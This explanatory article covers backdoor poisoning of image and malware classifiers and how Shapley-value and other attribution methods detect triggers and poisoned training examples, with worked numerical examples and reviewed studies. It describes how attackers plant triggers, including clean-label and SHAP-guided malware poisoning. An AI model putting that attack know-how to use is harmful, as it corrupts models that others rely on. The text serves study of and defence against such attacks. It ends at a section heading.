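# Using Shapley values to detect backdoor poisoning in training data

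## What is backdoor poisoning, and what does a Shapley value measure?

Backdoor poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker alters or adds training examples so that the trained model behaves normally except on inputs that carry a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Most research concerns classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into classes such as "stop sign" and "speed limit", or "malicious" and "benign". The attacker usually wants the model to assign every triggered input to one class, called the target class. The way training data is ordinarily collected makes such attacks possible. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) point out that large training sets commonly draw on many sources, often untrusted ones, and that this does little harm unless one of the sources is malicious.

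The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory, proposed by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, for dividing a joint result among the participants who produced it. A model's prediction is also a joint result, produced by the input's features, the training examples and the network's neurons. If the rule assigns much of the credit for a suspicious prediction to a few pixels or neurons, a defender can inspect them for signs of a backdoor.

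### From poisoned data to a triggered mistake

The earliest demonstrations date from 2017, and later work most often cites the one in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). They began with MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and a network that classifies 99.5% of them correctly. They copied randomly chosen training images, added one bright pixel (or a small pattern of bright pixels) to the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies false labels. Then they trained the network on the original images and the altered copies together. That corner is dark in every clean image, so the trigger never appears by accident, and the network can learn that a bright corner overrides the shape of the digit.

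Gu and colleagues repeated this for all 90 pairs of a true digit and a target digit. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some runs it fell. The network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. The attack still worked when triggered copies made up only 10% of the training data. In a few runs, they had to change the training settings before the network would learn the poisoned labels, which someone who only supplies data could not do.

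In their second experiment, Gu and colleagues used photographs of American traffic signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, either a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or flower. The poisoned detectors misclassified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They then put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

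A backdoor can go unnoticed because the buyer of a model normally checks it on held-out clean examples, which contain no triggers and so test only the behaviour that the attacker has left alone. In the traffic-sign experiment, the honestly trained detector scored 90.0% on average and the three poisoned ones scored between 87.1% and 90.2%, which Gu and colleagues call comparable. But on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 84.7% with the flower trigger, 82.9% with the square and 76.3% with the bomb. A careful buyer might have wondered about the last figure, but only by comparing it with the score of an honestly trained detector, which someone who needs to buy a detector would not have.

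The attack success rate would expose the backdoor. Turner and colleagues define it as the share of test inputs from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target class once the trigger is added. They exclude inputs from the target class because these would inflate the rate. With ten classes of equal size, even an accurate model with no backdoor would score about 10% if they were included. But computing the rate requires the trigger, which the defender does not have.

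### Who controls the training, and who controls the labels

In the BadNets scenario, the attacker trains the model. The victim either hands over a network design and gets back a trained model, or downloads one from a public repository. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, call this full control. They contrast it with partial control, in which the attacker can add examples to the training set but someone else trains the model. Under full control, the victim never sees the poisoned data and can examine only the model and its inputs. When the attacker has only partial control, the trainer can inspect the training set, remove suspected poison and train on the rest, which is called sanitisation.

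Recent work on finding poisoned examples mostly assumes that the attacker has only partial control. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a detector for poisoned training images, is typical. The attacker is a malicious contributor who can change some of the images and, where the attack needs it, their labels, but has no influence over the training. The defender has the whole dataset and can train any model on it, but does not know whether there is any poison, how much, what the trigger looks like or which class it targets. The defender also has a small set of examples known to be clean, 30 per class in the main experiments. This last assumption is demanding, because somebody has to vouch for those examples.

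Poisoning attacks also differ in whether the attacker controls the labels. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker takes examples from other classes, adds the trigger and relabels them as the target class. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. Sometimes the attacker cannot choose the labels. Companies that build malware detectors, for example, buy large feeds of files that anyone can submit, but independent antivirus engines assign the labels. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) therefore treat clean labels as necessary for attacking these detectors. They use SHAP values, a form of Shapley value, to choose which features of a file should carry the trigger.

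Dirty-label poisoning works well, but the false labels make it easier to detect. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and ran it over a training set of 50,000, in which 100 images carried a trigger and a false label. They ranked the images by loss, a measure of how badly the classifier's prediction fits the label. Among the roughly 300 images with the highest loss, about 20 were poisoned. That is a recall of only 20%, but about one in fifteen of these images was poisoned, compared with one in 500 in the full training set. Since all the poisoned images carry the same pattern, a human inspector needs to see only a few to notice it.

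Clean-label poisoning removes this clue, but adding a plain trigger to correctly labelled images makes a weak attack. When Turner and colleagues tried it, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one class, even with a quarter of the target class poisoned. The model can learn the label "bird" from the bird in the picture, without relying on a mark in the corner. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) gives the same explanation for text: the content already fits the label, so the model is less likely to associate the label with the trigger. Turner and colleagues solved this by slightly altering the poisoned images to make their ordinary features harder to recognise, so that the trigger was easier to learn than those features.

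It is not fully settled how strong clean-label attacks have become since then. *Narcissus* (2022) reports success with poison amounting to 0.05% of the training set, and *Checkerboard* (2026) reports highly effective clean-label backdoors from an attacker who has no access to the training data and trains no model. Yang and colleagues tested neither of these attacks, but they tried four older clean-label methods. On the two harder of their three image datasets, they dropped three of the four, including the one from Turner and colleagues, because no configuration they tried reached 80% success. So the threat depends a good deal on the attack and the dataset. Evaluations of detectors also tend to include only the attacks that the experimenters could get working.

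How to interpret a detection result depends on whether the poison is dirty-label or clean-label. Dirty-label poison has two detectable signs, the trigger and the mismatch between content and label. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes that simple label checks can expose dirty-label poison but not clean-label poison. A detector that only finds wrong labels will therefore look excellent when tested on dirty-label poison, even though it is useless against clean-label poison.

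The poisoning rate is usually the poisoned share of the whole training set. For clean-label attacks, where all the poisoned examples are in one class, papers often give the share of that class instead. In *Narcissus*, the poisoned examples make up 0.05% of the training set, which is 0.5% of the target class.

### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value needs two ingredients: a set of players and a payoff for every group of them, including the empty group and the full one. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. To find what one employee contributes, look at every group of colleagues that could be present without her, see how much the profit rises when she joins, and take a weighted average of the rises. With n players, v(S) for the payoff of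 a group S, and |S| for the size of that group, the Shapley value of player i is

φ(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where the sum runs over all groups S that do not contain i. The weight looks forbidding but has a plain meaning. Imagine that the players arrive one at a time in random order. The weight is the probability that exactly the members of S are there when i arrives. The Shapley value is therefore a player's average marginal contribution over all orders in which the players could join.

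Its appeal rests on four properties, or axioms, which no other rule satisfies together.

- Efficiency: the values of all players add up to the payoff of the full group minus the payoff of the empty one.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them receive the same value.
- Null player: a player who never changes the payoff receives zero.
- Additivity: if a payoff is the sum of two other payoffs, each player's value is the sum of the values that the player has under those two.

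A small example shows the rule at work. Take a malicious file that carries a backdoor trigger, and let the payoff be the probability with which a poisoned classifier calls the file "benign". There are two players, the malicious content and the trigger. With neither present, the probability is 0.5. With the content alone it is 0.1, since the classifier still recognises ordinary malware. With the trigger alone it is 0.9, and with both it is 0.95. Two players can arrive in two orders:

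| Order of arrival | Content adds | Trigger adds |
|---|---|---|
| Content, then trigger | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 | 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 |
| Trigger, then content | 0.95 − 0.9 = 0.05 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.175 | 0.625 |

The trigger receives 0.625 and the content −0.175. They sum to 0.45, which is the distance from 0.5 to 0.95, as efficiency requires.

Simpler measures fail that test. If a defender measured the effect of removing each player from the complete file, the trigger would get 0.85 and the content 0.05, for a total of 0.90, twice the actual change. If the defender measured the effect of each player alone, the trigger would get 0.4 and the content −0.4, for a total of zero. Both measures fail because the players interact: together they raise the probability by 0.45 more than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley value gives each player its separate effect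 plus half of that 0.45.

An even split is a convention, though, and combining the two contributions into a single number, −0.175, loses information. The content pushes the classifier hard towards "malicious" when it is added first, but very slightly towards "benign" when it is added after the trigger. The trigger has switched off the classifier's response to malware, which is what a backdoor does.

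The sign of a Shapley value also depends on the payoff. If the payoff were the probability of "malicious", every value would change sign and the trigger would receive −0.625. Severi and colleagues use that convention, in which features with positive values push the prediction towards malware and those with negative values push it towards harmless software.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

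A classifier needs a number in every position of its input, so a pixel can't simply be left out. Anyone applying the Shapley value to the features of an input must first decide what values the model should receive in place of the features missing from a group.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known answer. SHAP defines the payoff of a group of features as the prediction one would expect when knowing only those features. The empty group gets the average prediction, the full group gets the actual prediction for the input, and the SHAP values add up to the difference. To estimate the expected prediction, one keeps the known features fixed and fills in the others from background data, usually a sample of real examples. One then runs the model on each resulting composite and averages the outputs.

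Chen and colleagues distinguish three common ways to fill in missing features. The *baseline* method takes the values from a single reference input, such as all zeros. The *marginal* method draws them from real examples without regard to the features that are present. The *conditional* method draws only values that are plausible given the features that are present. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional method but used the marginal one in practice, because conditional expectations are hard to estimate.

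None of these methods is neutral. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with a baseline of zeros. Being male receives a value of zero if the data code "male" as 0 and −10 if they code it as 1, even though the model and the person are the same. The marginal method avoids this problem but gives the model combinations of feature values that may resemble nothing in the data. The conditional method keeps the inputs realistic but spreads credit over correlated features, including some that the model never uses.

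The choice of background data affects how strongly a backdoor trigger shows up in SHAP values. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP value of a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and its average in the background. If a trigger is a single pixel with weight w that is 1 when present and 0 otherwise, its SHAP value in an image that carries it is w when the background is clean. The SHAP value falls to w(1 − q) if a share q of the background examples also carry the trigger. At poisoning rates of a few per cent, this reduction hardly matters. But a defender who takes the background from one suspicious class, where most of the examples might carry the trigger, could lose most of the signal.

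### Why exact values are out of reach, and what estimators do

With d features there are 2^d groups, so thirty features give about a billion. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which gives roughly 10^236 groups. Each group needs at least one run of the model, and usually one for every background example. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method works for every model. Practitioners either estimate the values or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model.

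Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values by simulating players arriving in random order. Here the players are features. The method draws a random order, starts from the background, switches the features to their real values one by one, and records how much the output changes at each step. It repeats this with other orders and averages the results. The estimate is unbiased, as *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) states for the case in which the players are datasets. This means that random sampling causes errors, but not in any particular direction, and using more orders makes the estimate more precise. The method is inefficient because each run of the model informs the values of at most two players, the one that has just arrived and the one about to arrive.

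KernelSHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, gets more information from each run. It draws random groups of features, records the payoff of each, and fits a linear formula that predicts the payoff from which features are present. The fitted coefficients estimate the Shapley values because the regression gives the most weight to very small and very large groups. Lundberg and Lee proved that with their weights, and with all groups included, the regression returns the Shapley values exactly. KernelSHAP has become a default for arbitrary models because it doesn't need to know how the model works internally.

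The estimators are still improving. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) replaces KernelSHAP's linear formula with a polynomial that includes interactions between features, and reports more accurate estimates. Practitioners had long known that KernelSHAP does better when groups are drawn in complementary pairs, each group together with the group of everything left out. *PolySHAP* proves that this pairing gives the same answer as fitting all two-way interactions explicitly. The result is useful for finding triggers because a backdoor is an interaction between the trigger and everything it overrides. In a benchmark by Witter and colleagues, cited in *PolySHAP*, KernelSHAP and permutation sampling both remain among the four most accurate methods.

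Computing Shapley values for decision trees and tree ensembles doesn't require sampling. A decision tree sorts an input by a series of yes-or-no tests, and an ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes TreeSHAP, which passes down each tree once while tracking the proportion of all feature groups that would end in each leaf. Because Shapley values are additive, TreeSHAP can then sum the results over the trees. The running time grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the greatest depth. For 100 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, that is about 230,000 elementary steps, regardless of the number of features.

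Even TreeSHAP's exact values depend on how it fills in missing features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two versions. One follows the proportions of training examples at each split of the tree, and the other averages over a separate reference dataset. Each is exact for its own payoff, but they disagree whenever features are correlated. This matters to a defender because the first version takes its background from the training data, including the poisoned examples.

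Deep networks have no equally clean solution. Deep SHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, is fast and passes contributions backwards through a network's layers, but it treats the features as independent and the network's components as linear.

### Features, training examples or neurons

The players in the formula don't have to be features. Researchers looking for backdoors have used three kinds of player, each with its own payoff, so a high value can be evidence of a backdoor in one setting and evidence against one in another.

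| Players | Payoff | A high value means | Suspicious sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of one input | The model's output for one class | The feature pushed the prediction towards that class | A few features with very high values for the target class |
| Training examples | Performance of a model trained on the chosen examples | The example makes the model better | A low or negative value |
| Neurons | Attack success rate with only the chosen neurons active | The neuron helps the backdoor to work | A high value |

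When the players are features, the aim is to find the trigger. The two-player example above treated the whole trigger as one player, but real triggers usually span several features. If a trigger works only when all k of its features are present, then by symmetry each feature gets an equal share of the joint effect. A one-pixel trigger therefore stands out, but each pixel of a hundred-pixel trigger gets only a hundredth of the credit, so a defender has to add up the pixels' values to see the trigger's full effect.

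Data Shapley treats training examples as the players, here with the aim of finding the poisoned ones. It takes far more computation than SHAP because, in principle, it requires training another model for every group of examples, though its estimators try to reduce this work. The method suits the search for bad data in general. *LAVA* (2023) tests several such valuation methods on backdoored, mislabelled and noisy data, and describes their common goal as finding low-quality training points. But a backdoored example may not count as low quality. If the payoff is accuracy on clean data, removing the poison changes that accuracy very little, so Data Shapley may miss it for the same reason that a backdoor can pass a buyer's test. A value for a whole example also can't show where in the image the trigger is. *2D-OOB* (2024) makes this point about conventional data valuation, which at most identifies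 the poisoned examples, and proposes valuing the individual cells of each example instead.

When neurons are the players, the aim is to find the damaged part of the network. Gu and colleagues had already found signs of one in their traffic-sign detectors, where three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer responded only when the trigger was present. *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (2021) takes the attack success rate as the payoff, so the neurons with the highest values are the ones to remove. Measuring that payoff requires triggered inputs, which the defender doesn't have, so the paper reconstructs a trigger from the model itself. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign images to that class; the target class should need an unusually small one. The Shapley values can be estimated with a good deal of error, because pruning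 requires only a rough ranking of the neurons. *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing* (2023) averages over only 40 rounds of sampling and reports that this is accurate enough to locate the poisoned neurons.

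## How does a trigger show up in feature attributions?

A backdoored model classifies the clean images in the target class by features of the object, such as the shape and digits of a speed-limit sign, but classifies the poisoned images largely by the trigger. The object's features vary in position, size and lighting from one photograph to the next, while the attacker normally uses the same trigger every time so that the model can learn it. Feature attributions score how much each input feature moved a prediction. If a defender computes them for every image in the class, the same few features should repeatedly score high in the poisoned images.

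In tabular data, such as the recorded properties of program files, ordinary features recur too, because each column always means the same thing. The clue to a trigger is a combination of features and values that recurs. Severi and colleagues define a backdoor in a malware classifier as a specific combination of features and selected values. File size might influence the classification of thousands of programs, but their sizes will differ. A few hundred files that share one exact size, and the same values in several other influential features, deserve a closer look. MDR, a method for cleaning malware datasets, applies SHAP values to such data.

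### Why correct labels weaken the signal

The trigger's score depends on what the rest of the example contributes. In the earlier example of a malicious file, the content pointed away from the target class, and the trigger received 0.625. Suppose instead that the same trigger is in a clean-label example, a harmless program correctly labelled "benign". The classifier's probability of "benign" is 0.5 with neither content nor trigger, 0.9 with either one alone, and 0.98 with both. The trigger raises the probability by 0.08 if it is added after the content and by 0.4 if it is added first, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.24. The content also receives 0.24.

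The trigger is as strong as before, since it still raises the classifier's output to 0.9 by itself. But the content alone would have produced almost the same output, so the Shapley values divide the attribution between the two. A defender who looked only at this file would have no reason to single out the trigger.

Across many files, the content's credit goes to different features and values, while the trigger's 0.24 always goes to the same ones. Recurrence across examples can therefore matter more than the size of a score in any one example. The defender has to find the subset of examples that share the trigger, because averaging over the whole class dilutes its score. If 5% of the class carries the trigger, its average score is 0.05 × 0.24 = 0.012.

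Successful clean-label attacks tend to restore some of the trigger's signal in the attributions. For instance, Turner and colleagues weakened the ordinary features of their poisoned images. If such a change cuts the probability based on content alone to 0.6, the trigger's value rises to 0.39.

| Example | Content alone | Trigger alone | Both | Value of trigger | Value of content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
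| Malicious file with trigger | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.625 | −0.175 |
| Benign file with trigger | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Benign file with trigger and weakened content | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.09 |

The problem also occurs only in the training set. When the attacker uses the backdoor, the trigger is in a malicious file whose content pushes the prediction in the opposite direction from the trigger. The first row of the table then applies, regardless of how the poisoned training samples were labeled.

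Some tests of trigger-finding methods avoid this difficulty because they use false labels. *2D-OOB*, which values individual cells of each training example, reports success in locating triggers in a set of 1,000 images. The experimenters had poisoned 15% of the images from one class and relabelled them as the target class. They expected the trigger's cells, about 1% of the total, to have high values because of the relabelling. That expectation is much less secure when the labels are correct.

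### Clustering the explanations of training images

In *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022) searched directly for the poisoned subset of a class. They used 32-by-32-pixel images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. For the dirty-label attack, they added a three-by-three-pixel yellow-green sticker to 50 km/h signs and relabelled them as 80 km/h signs. For the clean-label attack, they distorted some genuine 80 km/h signs to make them harder to recognise, then added the sticker and kept the original labels.

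After a small network was trained on the poisoned data, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produced a heatmap for each image in the 80 km/h class, showing how much each pixel contributed to that classification. LRP is not a Shapley method. It starts from the model's score for a class and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it among the neurons of each layer by fixed rules until it reaches the pixels. The total stays the same at every layer, which resembles the efficiency axiom, but LRP does not average a pixel's contribution over the orders in which pixels could be added.

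Schulth and colleagues kept the pixels that held 99% of the relevance in each heatmap, then compared heatmaps using the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. This distance depends on the shape of the patterns and doesn't depend on their position in the image, so heatmaps of a sticker remain similar even when its location varies. They then used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the class into two groups, one of which should contain the poisoned images.

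| Share of the class poisoned | Dirty-label: poison recall | Dirty-label: clean images flagged | Clean-label: poison recall | Clean-label: clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 99.9% | 0% | 98.7% | 0% |
| 15% | 100% | 0% | 96.7% | 0% |
| 10% | 92.9% | 0% | 98.2% | 0% |
| 5% | 90.8% | 0.1% | 96.3% | 0% |
| 2% | 0% | 46.1% | 100% | 45.6% |

The results are excellent at poisoning rates down to 5%. At 2% the method fails, although the dirty-label attack still succeeds every time. The recalls of 0% and 100% in the last row have the same cause. The algorithm has to return two groups, and when there is very little poison it splits the clean images roughly in half. All the poison ends up in one half, which was treated as the clean group in one experiment and the poisoned group in the other.

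A class with no poison would presumably split in much the same way. Schulth and colleagues avoid that problem by assuming the defender already knows which class is suspicious, but finding that class is a large part of detecting the poisoning.

Clean labels did not hurt the method here, despite the arithmetic above. The distortion probably helped by making the network depend on the sticker, as in the third row of the earlier table. The clustering also compares the shape of the heatmaps, not just the size of the scores. When Schulth and colleagues clustered the raw pixels instead, they found only about half of the dirty-label poison even when a third of the class was poisoned, so most of the signal comes from how the network uses the image.

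With strong stickers, their heatmap clustering found more of the poison than activation clustering, an older method that groups images by the values in a hidden layer of the network. At 5% dirty-label poison, for instance, heatmap clustering found 91% and activation clustering 21%. With fainter stickers and a third of the class poisoned, the order reversed. At a quarter of full strength, heatmap clustering found 74% of the poison and activation clustering 90%, although activation clustering also flagged more clean images. Their conclusion that heatmap clustering consistently beats activation clustering therefore holds for the strong stickers but not for all the fainter ones.

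### Checking inputs at test time

A defender without access to the training data can look for the trigger in the inputs the model receives. *MISA* (Kiourti, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that examines each input as the trained model classifies it. The defender needs full access to the network and a small set of clean images.

Kiourti and colleagues define their attribution scores by *integrated gradients*. This method starts from a reference input b, such as a black image, and fades in the real input x. At each step it measures how quickly the model's output F responds to a change in feature i. The score is

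IG(i) = (x(i) − b(i)) × ∫ ∂F(b + α(x − b)) / ∂x(i) dα

where α runs from 0 to 1. In words, the score is the feature's total change multiplied by its average effect along the way.

Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues (2024) point out in *Xplain* that the method draws on the Aumann-Shapley value. This value extends the Shapley value to players who can participate partially. Instead of adding whole players one at a time in every possible order, it increases all players' participation together at the same rate. Each player receives the sum of its marginal contributions along that path.

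Both rules divide the whole change in the output among the features, but they sometimes divide it differently. Suppose a model's output is x × y², and both features rise from 0 to 1. The output stays at 0 unless both features rise, so the Shapley value gives each of them 1/2. Integrated gradients give 1/3 to x and 2/3 to y, because the output responds twice as strongly to y at every point on the path. The two methods can therefore return different numbers even though, as Severi and colleagues write, the SHAP framework subsumes integrated gradients.

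In their experiments, Kiourti and colleagues computed the scores with Deep SHAP. MISA as tested therefore uses a Shapley method, though an approximate one. It works in three stages:

1. Compute the attribution map of the input for the class that the model has predicted.
2. Compare the map with those of clean images, using a one-class support vector machine. This is a classifier that learns what normal examples look like and flags anything else.
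3. If the map looks abnormal, cut out the features whose scores exceed the average by more than two standard deviations. Paste them into 100 clean images from other classes. If at least half of these images change to the predicted class, flag the input.

The detector begins with the pixels and, if it finds nothing, repeats the procedure on the outputs of the network's inner layers.

Kiourti and colleagues tested this on 409 backdoored models, trained on handwritten digits, clothing, small colour photographs and traffic signs. They report an AUC of 96%, meaning the detector scores a randomly chosen triggered image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 96% of the time. For triggers in a fixed position, the detector caught between 91% and 99% of triggered images, depending on the dataset. It also flagged about 15% of clean images on average, ranging from 0.5% for the digits to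 28% for the clothing. If one image in a thousand carried a trigger, a 15% false alarm rate would produce about 150 false alarms for every triggered image.

The second stage alone caught nearly every triggered image but also flagged about 70% of clean ones, so an unusual attribution map is weak evidence of a trigger. The third stage, which pastes the suspicious features into other images, removed most of these false alarms. It is another test of recurrence, because a trigger has to override the content of almost any image, whereas a feature that matters for ordinary reasons usually loses its effect in a different image.

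### Triggers that cover the whole image

A trigger can be a patch or a change to the whole picture. Kiourti and colleagues also tested photo filters like those on Instagram, and "smooth" triggers, which are faint patterns covering the entire picture. Using pixel-level attributions, they detected 0.3% of the filtered images and none of the smooth triggers, because these triggers are spread over every pixel and there is no small group of pixels to cut out. Pixel-level detection also fell as patches grew, from 94% for squares three pixels wide to 74% for squares eight pixels wide.

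Including the inner layers raised detection to 94% for filters and 99% for smooth triggers, presumably because a single neuron can respond to a pattern that covers thousands of pixels. It also raised the false alarm rate on models with no backdoor from 2.8% to 14.7%. Detection depended heavily on the choice of layer. In traffic-sign models, attributions at one late layer caught only 0.2% of triggered images, while those at several earlier layers caught more than 90%.

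In *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*, Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026) used three attribution methods to examine similar triggers in medical images. None of the three computes Shapley values. The *saliency* method measures how sensitive the predicted class is to each pixel. *Input×Gradient* multiplies that sensitivity by the pixel's value. *Guided Grad-CAM* combines pixel-level sensitivities with a coarse map from the last convolutional layer.

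Nikulins and colleagues used three quite different triggers. In one set of brain scans, they changed every black background pixel from 0 to 1, a difference nobody could see. In a second set, they shifted pixels slightly according to a smooth random pattern called Perlin noise. For photographs of skin lesions, they used pen marks that doctors had left on the skin, and labelled all the marked images "malignant". With 10% of the data poisoned, the attacks succeeded on 100%, 96% and 96% of test images, respectively.

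The attribution maps were judged with deletion and insertion curves on 25 test images per trigger. A deletion curve shows how the model's confidence changes as pixels are replaced, 250 at a time, starting with those that have the highest scores. An insertion curve shows how it changes as the same pixels are added back to a blank or noisy image. If the map has found the pixels that matter, confidence should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion.

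When the trigger was an altered background, only the saliency maps highlighted it. Guided Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient highlighted other parts of the scan. Input×Gradient probably missed the trigger because it multiplies each sensitivity by the pixel value, which is almost zero in the background. Even with the saliency maps, the deletion curve fell late, because any sizeable piece of the remaining background was enough to activate the backdoor.

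The Perlin noise curves were too erratic to interpret. Nikulins and colleagues suggest that the distortion overlaps the brain's real features, making the two hard to separate. All three methods highlighted the correct area for the pen marks.

These curves are weak evidence, however. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, object to such tests in general, because removing pixels creates images unlike anything the model saw in training. If the model's confidence changes, it may be because the image is unfamiliar, not because important pixels are missing. In the pen-mark experiment, for example, Nikulins and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with white, and the model classified an entirely white image as malignant with 100% confidence. For each trigger, they also tried several replacements and kept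 the one that performed best.

An experimenter can avoid this difficulty by restoring the highlighted pixels from the original image, which has no trigger, and checking whether the model returns to the right answer. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) tested seven attribution methods this way on 36 backdoored models in *What Do You See?*. Six of the seven failed to highlight the whole trigger. In one network with the trigger in a corner, restoring the area highlighted by simple gradients corrected 73% of predictions when the trigger was 20 pixels wide, but only 24% when it was 60 pixels wide. LIME, which like KernelSHAP fits a linear formula to the model's outputs on altered inputs, did much better in the same network, correcting 98% of predictions with the smaller trigger and 60% with the larger one. None of the seven methods was SHAP, so it isn't clear how well Shapley values would have done.

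### How the credit can go wrong

Correlation between features can make attributions misleading to a defender, even if the attacker knows nothing about attributions. Suppose a trigger consists of two feature values that always occur together in the poisoned data, and the model uses only the first. Marginal SHAP, which varies features independently, gives all the credit to the first. Conditional SHAP, if it learns the correlation from the poisoned data, can give half to each, because knowing either value reveals the other. The defender then sees both trigger features, but each has a lower score than the first would get from marginal SHAP.

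Redundancy causes a different problem. If either value alone raises the probability of the target class from 0.1 to 0.9, and both together also give 0.9, each has a Shapley value of 0.4. But removing only one leaves the probability at 0.9, so a defender who checks the scores by masking one feature at a time would wrongly conclude that both are harmless. Similarly, masking part of the altered background in the brain scans had little effect.

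Kumari and colleagues argue that integrated gradients handle related features badly because the method gives each feature its own score and changes all of them along a single straight path. They illustrate this with a trigger that works only in a certain position relative to a tree in the image. The trigger pixels and the tree together cause the mistake, but separate scores do not show the connection between them. They add that the output may hardly change over much of the path, so the gradients there give little information about what caused the prediction.

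*Xplain* is designed to correct these faults by adding random noise to the images along the path and including the reference image a second time. Tests compared it with integrated gradients and three newer variants on networks poisoned with one or two small patches. In the two-patch example, Xplain highlighted both patches, while the other methods missed at least one. In another network's training images, a decoy patch left the correct label in place and a real trigger changed it. The decoy caused the wrong classification in 0.02% of cases, against 98.35% for the real trigger, yet the other methods gave the decoy too much importance.

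This is useful evidence that a bright patch on an attribution map need not be a trigger, but it is weaker evidence for Xplain itself. Kumari and colleagues judged the trigger maps mostly by eye and did not measure how accurately each method located the patches. Their numerical comparison relies on insertion and deletion tests, which have the weakness already described. Xplain also loses part of the appeal of Shapley values, because its scores add up to the change in the output for a noisy version of the input rather than the input itself.

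The choice of background data can hide a trigger completely. If the reference is a black image, a black pixel in the input matches it and gets a score of exactly zero under integrated gradients. Shapley values with a single reference input also give the pixel zero, because switching it from missing to present changes nothing. Kiourti and colleagues used a black reference for three of their four datasets. At the pixel level, their detector would have missed a black patch on a white shirt, however strongly the model responded to it. Using a varied sample of real images as the background avoids this problem if the sample contains few triggered images.

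Sampling noise is worst for large triggers. For example, a trigger might have 100 pixels and work only when all of them are present. If a defender estimates Shapley values from 40 random pixel orderings, the last trigger pixel added in each ordering gets all the credit, because only that pixel changes the output. At least 60 of the 100 pixels then have a score of zero, so the map shows scattered dots instead of a patch.

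The trigger's recurrence also helps here. Over 100 poisoned images with the same trigger, the defender would have 4,000 orders, and each pixel would receive the credit about 40 times. Averaging over images does not cancel errors from a bad choice of background, because they push the score in the same direction in every image.

More samples don't improve every estimator. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) compares estimators on a small, poisoned subset of the MNIST digits, with training examples as the players. One version of KernelSHAP, which first discards players that seem unimportant, did well with few samples but got worse with more, apparently because it had discarded one of the poisoned examples. Filtering input features could discard part of a trigger in the same way.

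### Harmless shortcuts

Even a perfectly accurate attribution shows only what the model relies on, and models often rely on accidental patterns in the data. Researchers call these "Clever Hans" features, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Schulth and colleagues note that these features work the same way as clean-label poison, except that nobody puts them there on purpose. In both cases, a mark appears mostly in one class, the labels are correct, and the model learns the mark.

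The skin-lesion photographs contain many features that could be mistaken for a trigger. Nikulins and colleagues found rulers, date stamps, blue cloths, black borders and pen marks. Before they changed any labels, 294 of the 335 pen-marked images were benign and 41 were malignant. If pen marks are more common among benign lesions than malignant ones, a model trained on the unpoisoned data could learn to associate them with benign lesions. Its heatmaps would then show the same recurring bright spot as a backdoored model's. MISA's third stage would not tell the two apart, because pasting the pen mark into other photographs might well change their classification too.

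A defender may want to remove such a shortcut anyway, since it could lead a doctor to miss a cancer. But the heatmap alone doesn't prove an attack. To find out whether the marks are poison, someone has to trace where the images came from and check who labelled them.

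## How can SHAP values be used to clean a poisoned malware dataset?

Malware companies can rarely trace where all their training files came from. Severi and colleagues point out that a commercial classifier may need tens to hundreds of millions of files. Many of these come from open feeds. A defender who cannot check the sources has to look for poisoned samples by examining the files themselves.

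*Make Data Reliable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method called MDR. It uses SHAP values to find feature values shared by a suspicious group of benign files, then removes the files that carry them. Wang and colleagues developed MDR to defend against the attack by Severi and colleagues, in which the attacker also uses SHAP values.

### How SHAP values help the attacker

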